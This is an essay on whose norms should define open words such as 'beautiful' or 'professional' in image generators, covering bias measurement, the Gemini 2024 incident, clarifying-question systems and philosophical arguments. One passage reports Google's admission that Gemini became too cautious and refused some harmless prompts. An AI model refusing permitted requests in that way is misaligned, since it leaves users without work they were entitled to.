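The measure is the share of pictures that would have to change kind to match the target, so it is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two have nothing in common. In this invented example, two generators each draw 100 pictures of beautiful weddings, and the people of one town say which kind they find most beautiful.

| Kind of wedding | Generator A | Generator B | The town's answers |
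|---|---|---|---|
| Church, white dress | 90 | 25 | 60 |
| Hindu ceremony, red dress | 6 | 25 | 10 |
| Registry office | 3 | 25 | 25 |
| Other | 1 | 25 | 5 |

If the target is an equal share for each kind of wedding, generator B matches it exactly and generator A is 0.65 away. If the target is the town's answers, A is 0.30 away and B is 0.35 away, so A is closer even though it draws a white dress nine times out of ten. The formula works equally well with either target, so somebody has to choose one by deciding whose norms should define the word. Somebody also has to choose the kinds, because an auditor who split "Other" into Jewish, Muslim, Shinto and Yoruba weddings would get different distances from the same pictures.

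### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known attempt to add variety failed because it ignored context. In February 2024 Google launched a feature in Gemini that generated pictures of people, and about three weeks later it switched the feature off. Users had shown that Gemini drew German soldiers of the Second World War as a racially diverse group (Baum and Villasenor, 2024, *Rendering misrepresentation*). Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). A Meta image generator had a similar problem with the Founding Fathers of the United States.

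Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. He said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

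Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this kind of failure in other generators. They asked for pictures of people in real historical events and used software to label each face's apparent race as one of seven groups. DALL·E 3's pictures already showed, on average, about 1.3 more groups than the historical record supports. Adding an instruction to be diverse raised the excess to between 2.0 and 2.2. Even with that instruction, the excess fell to about 1.0 when a language model first looked up who took part and added the facts to the prompt.

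Looking up facts works for the soldiers, and would help with "a wedding in Kyoto in 1850", because there are records to consult. But no record settles what a beautiful wedding looks like, so for that request the system needs variety from one picture to the next. An instruction to make each picture diverse could produce a single wedding with a kilt, a red sari and a Shinto priest, which hardly anyone had in mind.

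Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in August 2024, using a new image model, Imagen 3. The feature was at first available only in English and to some paying users. Google announced technical improvements, better test sets and more attempts to provoke failures before release. It also ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of minors. Google did not explain in the announcement how Gemini would decide when to show a range of people.

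By January 2026, one of Google's models was drawing almost only white people in Balestri's audit. He used the programming interface, and the Gemini app may add its own instructions, so the result doesn't prove that Google overcorrected. The app also now uses a later model. According to Google's *Nano Banana 2*, that model can use image search, which could help with historical uniforms.

Other companies' corrections also depended on the wrong cues. When Baum and Villasenor tested DALL·E 3 in spring 2024, its prompt rewriting added the word "diverse" to "a group of rich people" but not to "rich people". All 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed a young white man in Western business dress, although the rewritten prompts did not mention age, sex or ethnicity. A rule triggered by the words "a group of" does not widen the range of people shown for "successful".

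### Asking first

A question avoids guessing, but it costs time, and most possible questions about a wedding are not worth asking. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define what a question is worth:

value = (expected quality of the best picture after the answer) − (expected quality of the best picture now)

If users' wishes match the town's answers in the table, a system that draws a church wedding without asking gives 60 percent of them the kind they want. Asking "What kind of ceremony?" first could raise that to 100 percent and would require only one short answer. A question about the colour of the napkins would gain almost nothing.

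*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that chooses questions in roughly this way. A language model lists what the picture might contain, with a probability and an importance score for each item. For a prompt about a homemade breakfast, it might give American food a probability of 9 percent and a fork 35 percent. The system asks about something both uncertain and important, such as the cuisine, and offers clickable answers.

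Users can also see the list and edit it. For a wedding, an entry such as "dress: white, 70 percent" would show the hidden norm before the system drew anything. Language models are also better at describing a distribution, as the list does, than at drawing from one. However, the suggested answers can narrow the choice again. In the breakfast example they are American, Indian, European and Chinese, so a Nigerian user has to type in their own answer.

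In more than 80 percent of cases, study participants preferred this system's pictures to those made directly from the short prompt. That mainly shows that more information helps. About 85 percent of participants found the editable list helpful.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model could question a simulated user who had the full description, and its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. With one question per missing detail, training raised that share from 28 to 78 percent. The gain came from better questions, since the trained and untrained versions both recovered about 14 percent without asking any.

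They then tested both versions with 76 people, who tried to recreate a photograph by writing a prompt and answering questions for as long as they liked.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per picture | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time per picture | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gain in similarity nearly doubled but stayed small, perhaps because the participants' own prompts were already long, with a median of 74 words. A short prompt like "a beautiful wedding" leaves far more to ask about. People answered fewer questions after training but wrote longer answers. More than seven minutes per picture is also a long time for someone who wants a quick illustration.

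The participants had the photograph in front of them throughout, so every question had a correct answer. Someone who types "a beautiful wedding" may have no picture in mind and may find out what they like only by looking at pictures. Pranav M R and colleagues mention a system, APPO, that changes the prompt according to which pictures the user picks. Its developers found that it has trouble recovering an important element missing from the original prompt. If every picture shows a church, picking the best one is unlikely to lead to a registry office, but a single question about the ceremony could.

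## Whose norms should settle the word

Auditors can measure how far a set of generated wedding images is from a target, but they can't measure which target is right, because that depends on whose standard should define a word like "beautiful". The standard could come from most speakers of the language, the user, several groups at once, expert judges, the developer, or the people in the picture.

### What most people mean

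According to the argument from common usage, words mean what speakers use them to mean, and someone who types "a beautiful house" with no further explanation expects an ordinary reading. The system should therefore draw the kind of house that most speakers call beautiful. People routinely interpret strangers' requests this way. A florist asked for "something nice for a funeral" offers the kind of flowers most people consider suitable.

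The difficulty is deciding whose usage to count. By Buschek and Thorp's figures, counting captions on the web would give an English speaker about 56 times the weight of a Swahili speaker. A company could instead count its customers, or the raters who stand in for them, but raters are a skewed group too. *Position* reports that almost 89 percent of the people who rated pictures for HPSv3 were between 18 and 40. Counting everyone in the world equally would give most of the weight to people who have never used an image generator.

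A request in English does not by itself show whose norms apply, because people in Leeds, Lagos and Pune all write in English. Even if a user in Leeds means by "professional" what other people in Leeds mean, the system would have to work out which community each user belongs to before it could apply the local meaning.

Even in a settled population, majorities can produce a house that nobody wants. Suppose there are three equal groups:

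- one likes old stone houses with small windows
- one likes old timber houses with large windows
- one likes new stone houses with large windows

If two-thirds of people prefer old houses to new ones, two-thirds prefer stone to timber and two-thirds prefer large windows to small ones, a system that follows the majority on each feature draws an old stone house with large windows, even if no group wants that combination. According to *Position*, the makers of Flux Krea made a similar complaint about reward models, arguing that averaging people's tastes leads to a "no-body's happy here" zone.

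### Does a model only mirror usage?

Some people defend a model's defaults by arguing that nobody chose them. In a blog post about coding tools, Microsoft (2026) describes a model's answer to a question without context as "a reflection of its training data". A model asked in an empty chat which web framework to use will probably answer React, because React dominates the training data. On this view, a generator that draws villas for "beautiful" merely reflects how people use the word, and anyone who dislikes the result should object to that usage.

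This defence contains a factual claim, that outputs match usage, and a moral claim, that whoever reflects a norm is not responsible for it. Evidence of narrowing counts against the factual claim, because when guidance turns a modest majority in the training captions into nearly all of the generated pictures, the model has exaggerated the usage it learned from.

*Position* attributes demographic bias mainly to the original training data, and aesthetic bias to preference training, in which developers deliberately build in human preferences. This division is too simple. Aesthetic filters select pictures for their looks before any preference training, and Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimising for a preference model's score can change a person's apparent race. But developers certainly decide to hire raters and train on their choices, so the model is not simply a mirror.

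A narrow default can still match what most people prefer. If most people find old houses more beautiful than new ones, a generator that draws only old houses when asked for a beautiful house exaggerates that preference but does not reverse it.

A model could turn every small gender majority in the captions into a large one and still follow the captions closely from word to word. The strong correlation that Girrbach and colleagues found between the captions and the gender of generated people therefore seems to support the mirror defence, but it doesn't rule out exaggeration.

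Matching people's usage perfectly would not settle the moral question either. A generator that reproduced its captions exactly would repeat the usage of people who were trying to sell something. One that reproduced how employers use "professional" would repeat their bias against natural hair. Developers also choose which captions to keep, which raters to hire and how strongly to apply guidance, so they could have made the villa less common even if they never chose it.

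### The person who asked

Another answer is that the user's own standard should decide. The picture is for her, and since "beautiful" does not specify a judge, she is the natural one. If she asks for a beautiful house and likes concrete bungalows, a system that gives her a villa has not given her what she would call beautiful.

But she has not stated her standard, so the system must infer it. For a new user, it may have only a name, a language or a location to go on, and these lead to stereotypes, such as snow and birch trees for anyone in Finland. The system could instead use only evidence about the individual, such as her past requests and choices, and ask her when it has none. That avoids the stereotypes, but it leaves the system with no standard to apply when a new user doesn't want to answer questions.

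*Position* defends the narrower claim that a user's explicit request should override averaged taste. It argues that people increasingly use image generators as creative tools, more like Photoshop than a consumer product, and that a tool should extend its user's agency. A general preference describes an imaginary average person, so a generator that beautifies a deliberately ugly picture serves that person instead of the user.

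The paper considers the objection that such pictures merely contain technical flaws and that pleasing the majority is a practical choice. It replies that only one of the 12 qualities it tested, a lack of clarity, might count as a flaw, and photographers often use blur on purpose. It also argues that the majority loses nothing, because Nano Banana and GPT-Image can make both conventional and deliberately unattractive pictures well. This is a good reply, because the majority's taste is no reason to refuse the minority if a generator can serve both.

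However, the argument does not settle how a model should interpret an open word, because the user has not explicitly requested a particular look. *Position* accepts that a system "may reasonably prioritize general preferences by default". Someone could agree with everything it says about explicit requests and still think that a prompt for "a beautiful house" should produce a villa.

Any objection to that default depends on the paper's further idea of "reversed alignment". Developers train a generator to match people's preferences, but people who keep seeing its pictures may adjust their taste to match it. The default would then affect even users who could easily have asked for something else.

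The evidence for this is thin. Some of the visual professionals in Dutoit and Caramiaux's study gave up their original ideas and worked with whatever Stable Diffusion produced, but this change of plans doesn't show that their taste changed. A proper test would give people either a narrow or a varied generator for several months and compare what they call beautiful before and after.

The user's authority also has limits when the picture shows someone else, even if the user states a standard, as the person who asked Grok to "fix" Katie Piper's face did.

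### Several standards at once

If two people can disagree about beauty without either being mistaken, a system that always applies one person's standard is unfair to the other. This is a reason to show several pictures, each beautiful by a different standard.

Taylor and colleagues make a related argument about how researchers evaluate pictures. They think any attempt to express aesthetic quality in a single number will be deeply flawed, so they want researchers to replace prescriptive measures with descriptive ones rather than seek a fairer universal score. A score for photorealism is not harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when researchers call it a score for "aesthetics", because that turns a description of how pictures can look into a rule about how they ought to look.

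With descriptive measures, a developer could report which styles or visual cultures a model handles best, and artists could choose a model accordingly. Tencent, for example, designed its generator Hunyuan-DiT to be better at Chinese visual elements. The creators of the AVA photo collection took a step toward such measures in 2012 by grouping photographs into 14 styles, including "motion blur" and "long exposure".

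*Position* supports the same conclusion with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value capture", in which a simple number replaces a rich value as the thing people pursue. For example, someone who wants to be healthy ends up chasing a daily step count. Developers who want beautiful pictures may likewise end up pursuing high reward scores.

Descriptive measures would make a developer's choices easier to see, but the developer would still have to make them. A team that knows how photorealistic each training image is, for example, must still decide how much photorealism it wants. Taylor and colleagues expect commercial resistance, because a company that admits different models suit different people can no longer claim that its own is the best.

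Pluralism is also hard to put into practice because a book cover or a wedding invitation usually has room for only one picture. A system could choose by lottery, giving each standard a chance in proportion to the number of people who hold it, so that every standard gets its share over many requests. But a lottery pleases fewer users on average than always following the majority, and a couple designing an invitation want a picture they like rather than a fair chance of getting one.

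Variety is not completely neutral either. A user who believes that only a religious ceremony is a real wedding will see including a registry office among four pictures of a "beautiful wedding" as taking a position. This seems to me a weak reason for a narrow default, since she can skip that picture more easily than someone else can ask for a kind of wedding the system never shows.

### Hume's good judges

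The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) that people who share a language all praise elegance and condemn affectation, because the words themselves express praise or blame. This agreement disappears when critics judge particular works.

Hume nevertheless thought some judges were better than others. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste a cask of wine. One finds it good except for a slight taste of leather, and the other tastes iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

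Hume concluded that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges. Such judges have good sense, perception fine enough to notice what others miss, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. By this argument, a generator should learn "beautiful" from them rather than from whoever happens to write captions or click on pictures.

One objection to relying on good judges is that somebody has to decide who they are. The argument is circular if we identify good judges by their liking for good pictures and then define good pictures as the ones those judges like. Hume replied that whether someone has the qualities of a good judge is a question of fact. For instance, others can find out how many paintings a person has studied without first agreeing on which paintings are beautiful.

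Developers' tests do not always meet this condition. HPSv3's raters qualified by agreeing with professional artists, which shows that they share the artists' preferences but not that they notice more than other people do. A test closer to the story of the cask would ask raters to find something that others can check, such as a shadow falling in the wrong direction.

Hume also relied on the test of time, and his example was Homer, who had pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in eighteenth-century London. HPSv3's low score for *The Scream* looks mistaken by this test. But the test also shows why relying on living experts is risky. *Position* notes that Fauvism, Expressionism and abstract art were all rejected at first. A reward model trained on the judgments of respected critics in 1905 might have penalised Matisse.

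Hume allowed that even good judges could differ blamelessly because of temperament, age or national custom. His example was a reader who prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. His judges could therefore reject a badly drawn house without having to choose between a farmhouse and a modern flat.

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson later asked why someone who is not an ideal critic should care what ideal critics enjoy. An art student has a reason, because the critics may lead her to pleasures she would otherwise miss. A couple choosing a wedding invitation have much less reason. Deferring to critics also works poorly for "normal", since practice doesn't make anyone an expert on which families are normal.

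### The developer's published standard

Somebody has to set a default, even if by accident. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who defend well-chosen defaults in public policy, give the example of a cafeteria, where some dish has to come first in the line whatever the manager intends. Developers' choices will likewise shape what "beautiful" produces, so they should publish their standard to let users criticise it or choose another product.

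But announcing a rule doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. *Position* calls the exclusion of unconventional pictures "pre-emptive governance" because the company rules them out through design before anyone asks for them. Users may not know whether a restriction protects them or the company's reputation.

A developer could reply that users consent to a product's defaults by choosing it. This is plausible for a model like Flux Krea, which has many competitors and whose makers openly tuned it to their own taste. It is less plausible when the generator is built into software people already use for work, or when the alternatives were trained with the same reward models.

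OpenAI and Anthropic have both published principles for their models. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent. An open word such as "professional" creates this kind of situation.

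*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes several rules about unstated preferences in the revised Model Spec. A model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. For example, it should not plan a bare white wedding for someone just because they asked for bare white rooms a year earlier. It should distinguish between what the user said and what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

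Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which OpenAI regards as a threat to human agency. He also reports that a model should answer an ambiguous question by covering all the possibilities if it can. For an image model asked for a wedding, that would favour showing several different weddings.

OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and Cornelißen reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer. But according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should also follow "relevant social and professional norms". In a difficult case, such as a woman with braids asking for a professional portrait, the word "relevant" does not specify which employer's norms apply. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples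 in the Spec have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases.

In *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to pay attention to people's unstated standards as well as their instructions. It also asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. This guidance on pluralism supports variety more directly than a rule about ambiguous questions does.

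Neither document defines a beautiful picture, which is understandable, because a company that published an official definition of beauty would immediately be asked what authority it had to set one. As a result, the published principles explain how to treat a user's preferences but not which standard applies when the user has given none. That standard comes from captions, filters and reward models instead.

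Published principles are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. Researchers can run such a test for taste only if the developer has stated what taste its models should have.

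### The people in the picture

The people shown in generated pictures have a different kind of claim. They did not write the prompt, but they are harmed if "ugly" produces pictures of old people or "professional" removes a headscarf. People should have a say in what harms them, so those depicted should help decide what these words mean.

They will disagree among themselves. One person with a facial scar may want to see scars in ordinary portraits, while another may prefer an editor that can remove hers. But people can disagree about an ideal and still agree on limits. Both might object to an editor that removes a scar when the user asked only for better lighting. If the picture shows an identifiable person, the group also doesn't need to agree, because that person can speak for herself.

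Taylor and colleagues warn against assuming that people always benefit from appearing more often. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor favoured images whose captions mentioned women, and the researchers expect such filtering to increase the risk that generators will produce sexual images of women. They call for research to test this prediction.

They compare the situation with a picture of the *Playboy* model Lena Forsén. Researchers at the University of Southern California scanned it in 1973, and computer scientists used it as a standard test image for decades without her consent. IEEE, a large engineering publisher, didn't ban it until 2024. A group that appears too often in this way may reasonably want fewer pictures of itself in a dataset, or at least control over how developers use them.

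Consent is a problem for the ratings as well. The photographers and voters on the contest site did not agree to the use of their photographs and votes in AVA, the largest source of the predictor's training data. The volunteers who made and rated the pictures in SAC did consent.

The people depicted can set limits on how a system applies "beautiful" or "normal" to them, but they can't provide a standard for everything else, because a picture of a house or a mountain may not show anyone.

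### The case for a shared default

A shared default requires no personal data and no setup before the first picture. It also gives people a common starting point. If two colleagues type the same prompt and get similar houses, they can discuss what to change, which is harder if each picture is based on a private profile.

Microsoft's blog post suggests another defence, that tests without context exaggerate the importance of defaults. A programmer who asks about frameworks usually has a project open, and its files show which ones she is using. A designer who has uploaded a client's brochure may likewise get a suitable house without describing it.

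This is a fair criticism of audits that present their results as typical of all use. But it does not help someone whose first prompt to an image generator is "a beautiful house", because that person sees only the default.

A default is usually considered acceptable if users can easily change it. This condition protects individual users better than it protects variety. Suppose 40 percent of users prefer modern houses, but a model draws old houses by default and only a quarter of them ask for a modern one. Everyone who asks gets a modern house, but only 10 percent of the pictures show one. If those pictures then fill websites and advertisements, modern houses will look much less popular than they are.

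### Asking users what they want

Surveys could show whether users would accept this trade-off, but most of the evidence comes from tests of particular systems. Most participants in Hahn and colleagues' study found an editable list of assumptions helpful. Participants in Maerten and colleagues' comparison only slightly preferred pictures optimised for their own taste to pictures optimised for someone else's. Users may therefore value being able to see and change an assumption more than having a system guess their taste, but this reading is tentative because the studies used different people and tasks.

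Developers have also consulted the public about general rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise describes the company's goal as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

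A developer that consults people has a better claim to authority than one that relies on its own taste. But a vote on how a chatbot should behave does not show what kind of house people find beautiful, and asking them to vote on houses would again raise the question of whose votes to count. A survey of users would also miss people who appear in the pictures but never use the product.

A useful survey would ask people which of several pictures they prefer and, as a separate question, what a system should do without information about their preference. Someone who loves white villas may still think a generator should show other houses too.

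### Three complaints with different remedies

Critics often combine the complaints that narrow defaults are unfair to the people depicted, take control away from users, and reduce variety in art. *Position* explains why these problems need different remedies. Research on fairness usually assumes a target for a whole set of pictures, such as equal numbers from each demographic group. Deliberately unattractive art has no such target, and the generator only has to follow the user's request.

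| Complaint | Who loses | Evidence to look for | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | People depicted, including those who never use the system | Some groups are missing or look worse across many pictures | Targets for sets of pictures, and limits agreed with the people depicted |
| Loss of control | The user | The system ignores requests or makes changes that nobody asked for | Better instruction following, and rewritten prompts that users can see and edit |
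| Loss of variety | Artists and audiences | Pictures for the same word look alike | Varied defaults, and models trained on different tastes |

Addressing one complaint can make another worse. Google tried to make Gemini show a range of people in its pictures, but this overrode the historical context that users had specified. Giving users more control lets them ask for an unusual house, but also lets them "fix" a stranger's face.

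Improvements in accuracy can also reduce artistic variety. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which artists enjoyed the glitches and strangeness of image generators and criticised newer models for becoming more realistic. A user who wants a hand with five fingers and an artist who prefers six need different things. Offering both a realistic and a strange style would help them, but it would not help a Nigerian pharmacist whose portraits are less flattering than a white colleague's in either style.
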